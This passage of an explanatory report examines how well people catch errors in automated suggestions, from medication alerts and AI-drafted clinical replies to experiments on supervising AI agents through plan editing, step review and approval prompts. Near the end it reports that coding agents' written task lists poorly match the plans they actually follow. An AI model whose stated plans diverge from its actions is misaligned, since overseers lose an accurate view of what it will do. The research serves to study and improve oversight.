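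*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) measured how correct and incorrect alerts affected prescribing errors. The participants, 120 medical students in their final two years, each received nine patient cases. Each case had a list of drugs to prescribe, one of which was dangerous for that patient. The software gave no alerts in three cases, correctly flagged the dangerous drug in three, and missed it in the other three, flagging a safe drug instead. The researchers told the students that the alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always check the built-in drug reference.

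| Advice from the software | Students missed the dangerous drug | Students left out a safe drug |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| Correct | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| Wrong | 77.8% | 64.3% |

Correct alerts prevented most of the errors students would otherwise have made. But when the software was wrong, students did much worse than with no software. Interruptions and longer cases had no measurable effect on automation bias.

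These figures also show how good the software has to be. If it flags a share x of dangerous orders, students miss 8.3% of those and 77.8% of the rest. They miss fewer than without alerts when

8.3x + 77.8(1 − x) < 49.1

which requires x to be above about 41%. The true threshold may be different, because people check less when software is usually right. In this experiment, every case in which the software missed the dangerous drug also contained a false alarm. Students may have dealt with the false alarm and stopped looking, so silence alone might do less damage.

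*Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (2019) analysed how the same students used the drug reference. They spent 34% of their time on it without alerts, 18% when the alerts were correct and 27% when they were wrong. Checking made errors less likely but did not reliably prevent them. When students opened the page that contradicted a false alarm, 45.9% still left out the safe drug.

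Experience only partly protects doctors from wrong suggestions, though students in a simulation may be more trusting than practising doctors. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

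### Which remedies have measured effects?

Hospitals have tried showing fewer alerts, which saves time but doesn't necessarily make staff pay more attention to those that remain. Ancker and colleagues cite a hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after it retired irrelevant alerts. The rate could have fallen that much without any change in the pharmacists' behaviour. If the hospital had removed 50 of every 100 alerts, all ones that pharmacists used to override, they would still accept the same 7 alerts, now out of 50, and the override rate would be 86%.

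Choosing which alerts to remove is hard. Van der Sijs asked doctors and hospital pharmacists about 24 alerts that clinicians frequently overrode and found few that the hospital could safely turn off for everyone. An alert that is useless to a heart specialist might still help a surgeon.

Another remedy is to sort alerts by severity and interrupt more forcefully for the serious ones. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* describes a hospital that used three alert levels. Its system intercepted 96.9% of prescriptions that triggered a mandatory alert, 54.2% of those that triggered a warning, and 1% of those that triggered a reminder. The reminders therefore gave little protection, but the levels covered different problems, so the figures don't isolate the effect of the alert design.

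Just labelling alerts by severity can backfire. When van der Sijs added severity levels to the text of alerts, doctors were better informed but overrode more of them. They may have used the labels to decide which alerts they could ignore, which is reasonable if the labels are right. An agent that marks its own actions "low risk" could have the same effect on users.

Some hospitals have also tried software that learns which alerts a clinician tends to dismiss and stops showing them. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* reports that this is feasible, but its evidence comes only from single-site studies. Such software, like agents that learn from past approvals, can't easily tell whether a clinician overrode an alert after considering it or because they were tired.

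An alert can warn about an order and also propose a different one. In the clinics that Ancker and colleagues studied, many reminders linked to a set of ready-made orders. A typical clinician accepted about 19% of reminders but almost no drug alerts. However, the reminders mostly concerned routine care, which may be easier to agree to than changing a prescription. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* examined an alert about treating high blood pressure in people with kidney disease. Clinicians overrode it 59.6% of the time and postponed it another 14.6%, often because they wanted to repeat the measurement or talk to the patient first. Some commented that the patient couldn't tolerate the recommended drug. Neither study compared the same alert with and without a proposed order, so the benefit of offering one is uncertain.

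Better responses to alerts also don't guarantee healthier patients. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) found that 58 of 69 studies reported better prescribing, but most of the studies were of poor quality. Eight of the 13 randomised trials reported an improvement. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* (Holbrook, Silva and colleagues, 2025) covered eight studies of drug interaction alerts, with 43,413 patients. The alerts modestly changed what clinicians prescribed but did not significantly reduce harmful interactions or deaths. Because these events are rare, the studies can't rule out a worthwhile benefit.

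### How far does the comparison with AI agents go?

A hospital alert warns a doctor about her own action, while an approve-or-deny prompt requires a user to check an AI agent's action. Doctors override most interaction alerts, and Claude Code's users approve the great majority of its permission prompts. In both cases, the easy click lets the action go ahead. But a doctor who dismisses an alert relies on her own judgment over the software's, whereas a user who approves a prompt relies on the agent's.

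A doctor who overrides an alert without reading it still gets the order she chose, which she may have thought about beforehand. Similarly, if the consultant had typed the competitor's address herself and dismissed a warning about it, she might have had a good reason. But if an agent added the address and she approves the email without reading it, no person has considered whether the address belongs there.

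Medication alerts and agent prompts also have different triggers. Medication software shows an alert when it detects a possible problem, so the alert is at least weak evidence of one. Many agent prompts appear because an action belongs to a category, such as sending email, so they aren't evidence of a problem. Override rates for medication alerts therefore can't predict how often people will approve a bad action by an agent.

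Automated readings of heart tracings are a closer match to AI oversight, because the software proposes a diagnosis and the doctor has to overrule it if it is wrong. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of tracings that software had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in about a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary treatment with heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners.

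## Do professionals find the errors in drafts they can edit?

Many clinicians now receive AI-written drafts of patient replies, visit notes and radiology reports, which they can edit before sending or signing. If being able to edit makes people check more carefully, the effect should appear among these clinicians, because they are experts and remain responsible for the result.

### Four faulty drafts

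Most American health systems let patients write to their clinic through a website called a patient portal. In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, Joshua Biro and colleagues (2025) tested how well physicians check AI-drafted replies to these messages. According to PcMED Project's summary, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites each received 18 patient messages with draft replies that they could edit before "sending". Four of the drafts contained an error.

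Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the four errors. One draft misspelled the name of a medicine, and another gave outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccination. A third overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each error, and 15 missed the ketoacidosis. On average, a physician caught about one third of the faulty drafts, and only one physician corrected all four. The editor in the second section's invented example caught 54%.

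For each faulty draft, seven to nine physicians (35% to 45%) sent it without any edits. By subtraction, another four to eight changed the text but left the error in. A record that someone edited a message is therefore weak evidence that they checked it.

Afterwards, 95% of the physicians said the drafts were helpful, 90% said they were trustworthy, and 75% said they were safe to use.

Biro and colleagues had no comparison group that wrote replies from scratch or answered an approve-or-deny prompt. Some physicians might have missed the ketoacidosis even without a draft, and they might have caught more or fewer errors with a yes-or-no question. The patients were fictitious, so a mistake couldn't hurt anyone. On the other hand, more than a fifth of the drafts were faulty, probably a higher share than in a tool hospitals would keep using. Biro and colleagues suspect that the physicians became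 less vigilant because most drafts were sound, so a more accurate tool could make them even less vigilant.

### Drafts in daily use

In real clinics, staff don't use most drafts. In *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia, Ma and colleagues, 2024), 162 clinicians at Stanford used 20% of the drafts on average. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covered this study and 22 others. The rate of use ranged from 12% to about 36% in the trials with real patients that reported it.

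In one of those trials, clinicians used only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing. This looks much more careful than the simulation, but clinicians in daily practice choose which drafts to use, and they may pick the ones for simple messages and write the difficult replies themselves. The usage figures also don't show how many errors reached patients, because they don't measure whether the replies were right.

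Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) similarly found, from 35 studies of AI-drafted replies, that clinicians seldom used the drafts and nearly always had to edit them before sending (*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*).

Researchers have less evidence about how far those edits go. Ming Tai-Seale and colleagues (2024) examined 10,679 replies from primary care, and their examples show physicians keeping a draft's pleasantries while changing its substance. A study by Shan Chen and colleagues (2024) suggests that the draft still influences the substance. Six cancer doctors answered 100 invented patient messages, some alone and some by editing a draft. According to Hu and colleagues, about 7% of the drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death. Like the drafts, the edited replies were longer than those the doctors wrote alone, and they were also more consistent.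 This would happen if the doctors kept to the topics in the drafts, even where they reworded the advice.

### When editing takes longer than writing

Hospitals bought these tools mainly to save time. Garcia and colleagues found no change in how long clinicians spent reading and answering messages, although the clinicians reported a lighter workload and less exhaustion. Tai-Seale and colleagues found that physicians with access to drafts spent more time reading, spent no less time replying, and sent longer replies.

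Newer results are slightly better. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) analysed the computer logs of 75 staff at a large New York health system and found that drafts shortened turnaround time by 6.76%. That is about 20 seconds per message, according to TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*, and reviewing the drafts may cancel out the saving. The software wrote a draft for every incoming message, including the 80% that nobody answered.

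Unused drafts take time too. If a clinician uses one draft in five, she discards four for each one she uses. If she spends 10 seconds glancing at each discarded draft, each one she uses has to save her at least 40 seconds to break even.

For a single draft, let w be the time it takes to compose a reply from scratch once the clinician has looked up the facts, and r the time it takes to read the draft. Let f be the share of the reply she has to rewrite, and k the time that rewriting takes compared with writing the same amount from scratch. Editing is faster if

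r + kfw < w

or, rearranged,

f < (1 − r/w) / k

Suppose a professional takes 120 seconds to write a reply and 40 seconds to read a draft. If she rewrites as fast as she writes (k = 1), editing saves time as long as she rewrites less than 67% of the draft. If fitting new sentences into someone else's text takes 50% longer than writing from scratch (k = 1.5), the limit falls to 44%.

The formula assumes that she looks up the facts whether she writes or edits. She usually has to open the patient's record to write from scratch, but she can skip that step when editing a fluent draft. If the lookup takes a minute and she skips it, editing takes at most 160 seconds with k = 1, compared with 180 for writing, so it is faster even if she rewrites every word. A tool can therefore appear to save time because people check less.

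In Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), Tim Burdick, a family physician and researcher, gives similar thresholds from experience. He says that a physician who has to edit 75% of a message may spend more time than if she had written it herself, and guesses that the share has to fall below 30% before drafts help substantially. Physicians he works with say drafts save them about 25% of their time on shorter messages.

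*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much editing AI drafts would need. The researchers had AI models draft replies to messages that clinicians had already answered. Another model then looked for each of the clinician's sentences in the draft. Sentences it couldn't find counted as text the clinician would have to add, and draft text that matched none of the clinician's sentences counted as text to delete. The researchers combined the two into one score, which they interpret as the share of editing the draft would save.

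The best models scored 25% to 26%, so roughly three quarters of the editing would remain. Burdick thinks writing from scratch becomes faster at about that point. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the best models, covered 43% of what the clinician wrote, but only 20% of its draft matched anything in her reply, so she would mostly be deleting text.

When the researchers used one clinician's reply as the draft for another, the saving was only 24%. Experts evidently disagree about what to write even when neither is wrong, so the amount of editing a draft needs is a poor measure of how many errors it contains. The study didn't observe anyone editing, and Dartmouth plans to measure actual editing time. The models tested were from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better, but no model can match both clinicians' preferences when they disagree.

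The time savings are no clearer for longer documents. *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation* describes a randomised trial in which 17 eye doctors in Kyoto wrote discharge documents for simulated patients. Those who edited AI drafts took longer to finish referrals. They finished each summary 59 seconds sooner on average, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 151 seconds sooner to 32 seconds later.

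### What is left in the record after editing

AI scribes listen to a consultation and draft the note for the patient's record. The note should be easier to check than a reply to a message, because the clinician can compare it with what she remembers of the consultation.

Clinicians do correct facts in AI-drafted notes. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) classified 713 edits to 200 notes. Tests and procedures featured in 40% of the edits, symptoms in 30% and medicines in 27%, while only 7% changed the style. In one example, a clinician changed a dose of an epilepsy drug from "one pump" to 500 mg. This is good evidence that experts do more than polish the wording. But the researchers analysed only notes that clinicians had edited and didn't count the errors that remained.

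Physicians differ widely in how much they edit AI-drafted notes. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, followed 31 physicians in California who volunteered to try an AI scribe. The physicians changed 9% of the words in the typical note, but individual averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. About 15% of the notes had no edits. In a separate sample of 356 drafts, physicians found that 5.3% contained an error that could seriously harm the patient if nobody corrected it. Because the two samples differed, the study can't show whether any of the unedited notes contained such an error.

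In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, junior doctors edited summaries of hospital stays, some written by physicians and others by AI, and senior doctors then compared the edited versions. The junior doctors made over 20% fewer edits to the AI summaries, even though these were 25% longer. After editing, the AI summaries were more complete than the physicians' but contained more false statements, a difference of about one point on a ten-point scale.

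Most of these false statements were minor, such as events in the wrong order. The researchers still call this the first evidence that AI drafts may lead hurried clinicians to make more documentation errors than they do now. The junior doctors edited both kinds of summary, so the difference comes from the drafts and how the doctors treated them, not from editing itself.

Professionals can do better when the error is an obvious fabrication. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports an audit of 50 AI drafts, one of which described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians who edited that draft removed the false treatment, and the least experienced one left it in. That is a high catch rate, but it comes from a single error.

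In radiology, the evidence on drafts is more favourable. In *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (2024), three radiologists edited simulated AI drafts, half of which contained one to three planted errors. They worked faster than with a standard template, and the number of clinically significant errors did not reliably change. With only three readers, though, the study could easily have missed a moderate increase in errors. HealthDay's *Generative AI model for draft radiological reporting improves documentation efficiency* (2025) describes a larger study at Northwestern University, where using drafts in daily work made reporting more efficient without reducing the reports' clinical quality.

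Radiology Business' *Radiologists see significant reduction in reading times with AI-generated reports* describes five radiologists who read 756 chest X-rays with AI-written reports. The share of reports they approved without changes rose considerably over time, which the researchers took as a sign of growing confidence. If the software stayed the same, its reports did not improve. The radiologists may have learned which of its phrases were acceptable, or they may have been checking less.

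### Errors that are not on the page

An editor can notice an omission only if she knows what the draft should contain. Omissions were the most common fault in the scribe drafts that Taylor and colleagues examined. They affected 18% of the drafts, while 11.5% contained something the software had made up. The 18% figure relies on physicians reporting the omissions they noticed while looking for them, so the true number may be higher.

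Audits differ on how common omissions are. *One note in three* (2026) checked 565 notes from three commercial scribes and found omissions in 15.4% of them. Omissions made up 23.1% of the errors it confirmed, compared with 54% to 86% in other published audits. *One note in three* attributes much of this difference to the methods used. Between 28% and 97% of the notes it sampled contained a confirmed failure, depending on the standard it applied.

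Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as an omission. The emergency department audit found omissions in six of its 50 drafts, but 21 of the 36 notes that physicians had written by hand for those six cases left out the same item as the draft. The missing details were probably unimportant, and an editor who didn't add them did no worse than most of her colleagues.

When a drafted reply to a patient leaves something out, it is often a question. Seegmiller and colleagues compared the content of clinicians' replies with what three small AI models wrote without special guidance.

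| Share of replies that contain | Clinicians | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about symptoms | 36% | 2% |
| Questions about medicines | 30% | 5% |
| A medical assessment | 34% | 89% |
| A treatment plan | 19% | 82% |

The models gave answers where clinicians would first have asked for more information. Dartmouth describes a 32-year-old woman who took a drug for acid reflux and was worried about constant nausea. The AI draft suggested that she might need to adjust her diet, and the physician replaced this with a question about whether she could be pregnant. Nothing in the draft was obviously wrong, so a physician who checked it sentence by sentence might have improved the dietary advice and sent it. The draft about a child's stomach bug in Biro's simulation had the same weakness.

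Outdated facts are also hard to find. The old vaccination advice would once have been correct, so a physician could notice the error only by knowing or looking up the current guidance. The consultant would have to open the attachment to see that it is last year's report.

Even visible errors can go uncorrected. All 20 physicians had the misspelled medicine name on their screens, and at least 13 sent it. Editing seems to work best when a visible error also contradicts something the reader already has in mind, such as what the patient has just said.

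According to *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, clinicians whose notes require complex reasoning spend more effort restoring missing details, and often either edit extensively or use AI only for the sections they consider reliable. Sorin and Klang (2026) point out in *AI Scribe Safety* that a small mistake left in a signed note can compound across a patient's record, because people copy and summarise signed notes and other AI tools read them.

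### Numbers that are already filled in

Prescription forms show how strongly a suggestion can influence people even when they can change it in a second. When a doctor orders a painkiller on a hospital computer, the form may already contain a number of tablets, which she can replace with any other number.

Alexander Chiu and colleagues studied a Connecticut health system that lowered this default from 30 opioid pills to 12 for patients going home after surgery (*Association of Lowering Default Pill Counts in Electronic Medical Record Systems With Postoperative Opioid Prescribing*, 2018). The share of prescriptions for exactly 30 pills fell from 39.7% to 12.9%, and the share for exactly 12 rose from 2.1% to 24.6%. The median prescription fell from 30 pills to 20.

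Concern about opioid addiction was growing at the time, so doctors might have prescribed fewer pills anyway. Juan Carlos Montoy and colleagues avoided this problem in a 2020 experiment by randomly varying the default in two emergency departments. For every extra tablet in the default, clinicians prescribed 0.19 more tablets on average. At that rate, raising the default from 5 to 15 tablets would add about two tablets to the average prescription.

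Most prescribers evidently didn't just accept the default number of tablets, since a one-tablet change in the default would then have changed the prescription by one tablet. But the default still influenced how many tablets they prescribed, and they had little reason to notice. In these hospitals that was useful, because a lower default reduced the number of leftover pills. A default that is too high would increase it, and the form would look just as normal. The same applies to an agent that fills in a payment amount or the number of days to keep a backup.

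### Translators and scientists

Professional translators have edited machine output for decades, a practice they call post-editing. In *The Efficacy of Human Post-Editing for Language Translation* (2013), Spence Green, Jeffrey Heer and Christopher Manning compared post-editing with unaided translation from English into Arabic, French and German. Post-editing was faster and produced better translations.

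This result is much better than the one for patient messages, probably partly because translators can compare the draft with the original sentence by sentence and see if the machine left out a clause. A physician reading a draft reply has no text that shows what a complete answer would contain.

The draft still influences the edited text. In *Post-editese: An Exacerbated Translationese* (2019), Antonio Toral compared post-edited translations with ones written from scratch. The post-edited texts used simpler language and stayed closer to the structure of the source language. Post-editors may remove the mistakes but keep choices they would not have made themselves, which matters more for a novel than for a manual.

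In *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, Hazra, Majumder and colleagues (2026) tested how the source of a draft affects editing. They recruited 300 people with a background in computer science to edit research paper abstracts, and analysed the work of 297. Some edited the published abstract, and others edited one that GPT-4o had written from the same paper. Half of each group knew which kind they had. Three reviewers then judged each edited abstract against the published one, and editors could earn a $15 bonus if the reviewers accepted their work.

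| Abstract | Average edit distance (characters) | Accepted by reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written, source hidden | 310 | 73.0% |
| Human-written, source known | 248 | 73.6% |
| AI-written, source hidden | 245 | 70.6% |
| AI-written, source known | 211 | 77.3% |

When people didn't know the source, they changed the AI abstracts less, by about 65 characters on average. They also rated these abstracts more readable, and people who found an abstract more readable edited it less. People with doctorates, however, edited the AI text more heavily, perhaps because they recognised its style.

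Reviewers accepted edited AI and human abstracts at similar rates, so less editing did no measurable harm. But the researchers had checked the material given to GPT-4o for factual accuracy, and they didn't plant errors in the abstracts. The experiment therefore shows that people leave smooth text alone. This is reasonable when the text is sound, but the draft about the child's stomach bug was probably smooth too.

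People who knew that AI had written their abstract changed slightly less of it than people who didn't know, though the difference could be due to chance. So a label such as "AI-generated draft" above the consultant's email probably wouldn't lead her to change more of it.

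## What happens when the designs are tested against each other?

Physicians who could edit drafted replies caught about a third of the faulty ones, and testers who answered approve-or-deny prompts caught 14% of dangerous commands. These figures don't show which design is better, because the people, tasks and errors all differed. A direct comparison would give people the same tasks and assign the designs at random. Several experiments come close, but most change more than one thing at a time.

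### Editing the plan or reviewing the steps

In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 online workers used an AI agent for six everyday tasks, such as exchanging currency, setting alarms and planning a trip to Japan. The agent started each task with a numbered plan, then turned each main step into one action, such as a bank transfer. Everything ran in a simulation, so no real money moved.

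The researchers randomly divided the workers into four groups of 60 to 64. One group could edit the plan before the agent started, by rewriting, adding, deleting or splitting steps. Another took the plan as it was but reviewed each action before it ran. A third group did both, and the fourth had to accept whatever the agent did. Workers earned a small bonus for every high-quality plan and every correct result.

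Everyone started from the same six plans, three perfect and three flawed. The researchers scored the plans from 1 to 5 before and after editing, and checked whether each task ended with the correct result.

| Task | Plan score before editing | Plan score after editing | Correct results: no involvement | Step review only | Plan editing only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | 2.0 | 2.3–2.4 | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
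| Credit card payment | 3.0 | 2.9 | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
| TV repair booking | 3.0 | 2.7–2.9 | 44% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
| Alarms | 5.0 | 4.3–4.8 | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Flight booking | 5.0 | 4.6–4.8 | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
| Trip to Japan | 5.0 | 4.6–4.7 | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Average | 3.8 | 3.6–3.7 | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

Editing made all three perfect plans worse on average, partly because a plan with the top score can only lose points when changed. But for the alarms, editing also made the results worse. About 92% of the people who couldn't edit the plan got the right alarms, compared with 78% of those who could. In the second section's invented example, an editor spoils only 0.5% of sound proposals, which looks optimistic next to a loss of 14 percentage points.

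Editing improved only one of the three flawed plans. In the currency task, the user wanted to buy euros and also sell dollars, and the plan put both transactions into one step. Since the agent took one action per step, it skipped the second transaction. A tutorial had explained this rule, and the screen had a button for splitting a step. People who couldn't edit the plan had no chance of success, and only about one in nine of those who could edit it got the right result.

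People used the editing buttons most often to delete steps (394 times), followed by adding steps (183) and splitting them (126). One participant complained that the plans were far too detailed, and others may have removed details that the agent needed. Another participant wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)."

Step review clearly helped with only one task, the trip to Japan. The plan was sound, but the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. People who reviewed the steps could correct this, and their success rate rose from about 5% to more than 20%, though most still ended up with a wrong result. The researchers' analysis of step review left out cases where editing had already made the plan worse. This omission favours the groups that could edit. The table includes those cases, and the benefit for the Japan trip is about the same either way.

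In the step review, people could choose "Proceed" at each action, send the agent written feedback, or specify a different action themselves, so it was not an approve-or-deny prompt. They replaced actions 445 times and gave feedback before an action 91 times. Reviewers who could only refuse the wrong itinerary might have done worse, because they would have depended on the agent to find a better one. The experiment therefore mainly compares editing a whole plan in advance with editing single actions just before they run.

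It also shows that some errors arise only after people have edited the plan. In 235 of 717 cases, a task with a perfect plan still ended with a wrong result. In nearly half of these failures, the agent chose the right kind of action but filled in a wrong value. If the consultant's agent had shown her a plan to look up the client's addresses, attach the report and send it, she would have had nothing to correct. The competitor's address would have appeared only when the agent filled in the recipients.

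He and colleagues expected people who took part in planning to become better at judging when to trust the agent. They asked participants whether they trusted each plan to lead to the correct outcome, and counted an answer as right if the person trusted a perfect plan or distrusted a flawed one. All four groups scored 50% or 51%, about what someone would score by trusting every plan, since half of the original plans were perfect. For the tasks that started with flawed plans, only 3% to 27% of answers were right. Step review didn't make people better at judging the results either.

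People who edited plans were less confident in them and found the work more demanding and frustrating. Their confidence apparently fell for good and bad plans alike, though the drop would have been useful if it had been limited to the flawed ones.

The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is now several generations old. Current agents would make far fewer mistakes in such tasks, so the exact success rates are out of date. However, the agent already handled the alarm and flight tasks well, so these give some idea of what happens with a more reliable agent. In both, the group with no involvement got the most correct results, so inviting people to edit can make results worse when there is little to fix. The experiment measured whether tasks succeeded, not whether people stopped something harmful, so it doesn't show that people should stop supervising good agents.

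### Who draws the first route?

Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, tested whether people make better decisions when the computer proposes something first. They gave 30 airline pilots four situations in which bad weather blocked the planned route, and the pilots had to find a new one with a computer's help. Ten pilots used each of three designs.

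In the sketching design, the pilot plotted a route on a map point by point, and the computer worked out the fuel, arrival time and best altitudes. The constraints design added a search tool that found the shortest route within limits the pilot set on turbulence and rain. In the automatic design, the computer also suggested a route as soon as the problem appeared. Pilots could accept the route, change the limits or sketch a different one, so it was in effect an editable suggestion.

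The researchers chose one of the four situations because the computer would handle it badly. The computer treated weather forecasts as certain, and it automatically suggested a route between two severe thunderstorms over Texas that could easily have merged. Four of the ten pilots who received this suggestion chose the route, as did three of the ten with the constraints design. Only one of the ten pilots who had to sketch a route chose it, after coming up with it himself.

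With groups this small, the difference between four out of ten and one out of ten could easily be due to chance (exact test, p ≈ 0.30). The other situations provide firmer evidence that the design influenced decisions.

In one of them, the computer's route was reasonable, and nine of the ten pilots in each of the constraints and automatic groups chose it. Only two of the ten sketching pilots did, while six of the other eight left more space between the aircraft and the storm. The difference was statistically significant and just as large when pilots had to ask for the computer's route as when the computer provided it automatically.

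Layton and colleagues had the pilots think aloud, which helps explain the difference. Pilots who sketched a route had to zoom in on the map to choose each next point. At one point north of the storm, they could then see that the direct way passed close to the forecast bad weather, and several began to wonder what would happen if the forecast was wrong. Most pilots who were given a finished route looked at it on a map of the whole country and thought it was fine. They had the same data, but nothing about their task led them to open the close-up view.

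The researchers made a similar mistake. They had predicted that pilots who received suggestions would think less about uncertain forecasts, but didn't realise this would matter in that situation until they saw the results.

The pilots who accepted the dangerous suggestion over Texas had considered other routes first. Nine of the ten pilots in the automatic group worked out alternatives in different directions, more than in either of the other groups. Several created the better route to the west but rejected it because the forecast included moderate turbulence near the end. They then went back to the computer's route without asking whether the storms on either side of it might grow. One of them said afterwards that he preferred the western route.

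This challenges the idea that editable suggestions work by making people engage. These pilots engaged a great deal, but they judged their own alternative more strictly than the route already on the screen. A person who rewrites part of an agent's draft may similarly look for faults in her own version and leave the rest unchanged because it seems safe.

Sketching also had drawbacks. The pilots were better than the computer at questioning the forecast, but worse at searching through many possible routes. In another situation, a tailwind favoured a northern route, but four of the ten sketching pilots went south, which took about eight minutes longer and used 3% more fuel. Three of the sketching pilots had never looked at the wind. All ten pilots in the automatic group and nine in the constraints group went north. Over Texas, one sketching pilot went all the way around the storms and used 24%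 more fuel than a more sensible route would have.

Researchers have also studied the same three designs with airline dispatchers, who plan flights from the ground. In *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems*, Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997) drew on experiments with 27 dispatchers and the 30 pilots. They concluded that a suggestion that arrives while someone is still working out the problem can change how that person sees the situation and compares the options.

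### Software that comments on a person's work

One way to avoid this effect is to let the person go first and have the software look for mistakes. Stephanie Guerlain, Philip Smith and colleagues tested this with hospital laboratory staff in an experiment published in 1999. The staff had to work out which antibodies a patient's blood contained, so that the hospital could find compatible blood for a transfusion. Laboratory staff usually do this by ruling out candidates one by one.

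The participants marked their conclusions on a computer screen. For half of them, the software checked each step against its own rules and displayed a comment if a step seemed wrong, such as ruling out an antibody too early. On the cases the software was designed for, the comments almost eliminated wrong answers, while many people without them made mistakes. On a case that its rules did not fully cover, people with the comments did no worse than people without them.

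When software that comments on a person's own work makes no comment, she still has the answer she reached from the data, whereas nobody has a separate answer if an agent's draft is wrong and the error goes unnoticed. However, hospital drug alerts also comment on a person's own work, and doctors override most of them. Comments seem to help when they are usually right and concern the step the person has just taken.

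The other drawback is that the person has to do all the work, which is more reasonable for a blood transfusion than for a routine email.

### Choosing between several drafts

People can also influence AI-written text without editing it, by telling the model what to focus on or choosing from several versions. In 2023, Zijian Ding and colleagues compared these methods with ones that also involved editing, by having people create news headlines with a language model. Guiding the model and selecting from its output gave the most benefit for the least time and effort. The model's headlines were satisfactory on average, but people still had to deal with the bad ones. Participants who had help from the model felt no less in control than those who could write freely.

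Headlines suit this method well because they are short enough to compare at a glance, and a headline that someone dislikes is rarely dangerous. Ding and colleagues focused on the headlines' quality, so their results don't show whether people who select a version would notice a serious error in it.

Selection also works only if at least one of the versions is right. If 5% of drafts had a wrong recipient and the errors were independent, all three drafts would be wrong only about once in 8,000 times. But if the agent confused two people with the same surname, it would probably do so in every draft, and the consultant would have only emails addressed to the competitor to choose from.

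Versions that differ in substance would be more useful. Layton and colleagues suggested that the computer show the best route on each side of a storm, so that pilots would have to look at the weather to choose. They also warned that people might consider only the routes on the screen and miss a better one.

### Plans, steps and agents that use a web browser

*Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct comparison with current AI agents. A computer-use agent operates websites and programs by clicking and typing, as a person would. The researchers compared four oversight strategies by having 48 people supervise such an agent on live websites. The strategies differed in how the person and the agent divided the work and how closely the person was involved.

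The choice of strategy more clearly affected how often people encountered a problematic action than whether they corrected one. The agent took fewer problematic actions under plan-based strategies, but once such an action was visible, people using those strategies had no similarly large advantage in stopping it. Whether people intervened depended partly on whether they could recognise that a risky moment needed their judgment. Participants rated no strategy best on every measure, and their trust in the agent differed most clearly between situations.

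Preventing problematic actions can matter more than stopping a larger share of them. In a hypothetical example, 10% of an agent's actions are problematic and the person overseeing it stops 40% of those, so 6% of all actions go wrong. If a plan halves the number of problematic actions, only 3% go wrong, even though the person still stops 40% of them. Without the plan, the person would have to stop 70% to get the same result, a higher rate than in most of the experiments with approve-or-deny prompts.

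This result may not contradict He and colleagues' finding that people often made plans worse, since the two studies measured different things. If someone deletes a necessary detail from a plan, the task may fail without the agent doing anything it shouldn't. The benefit that Chen and colleagues found might also come from the agent having an agreed plan, whether or not the person changed it. With only 48 participants and four strategies, their study is too small to separate these explanations, and people who use an agent every day may behave differently.

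A plan can prevent problems only if it describes what the agent will do. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) analysed 5,851 real sessions with coding agents. In 535 of them, the agent filled in a formal task list and also described its plans in ordinary sentences. The two kinds of plan matched poorly, with an average score of 0.275 on a scale where 1 means full agreement. The agent typically wrote the list early, based on the user's request. It usually wrote the plans in sentences later, after reading the code, and they described the next few steps in more detail. A user who had carefully edited the early list would have had no say in many of those steps.

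Better tools for checking an agent's actions may not solve the problem either. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three studies of how people look for errors in records of a computer-use agent's actions. People found a basic list of actions cumbersome to check. A new interface helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but not meaningfully more accurate.

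In that study, confidence rose but accuracy did not improve much. In the plan-editing experiment, confidence fell and judgment did not improve at all. Developers therefore learn little about how many errors a new approval screen lets through by asking users how confident they feel or how much they like the screen.

### What would a fair test look like?

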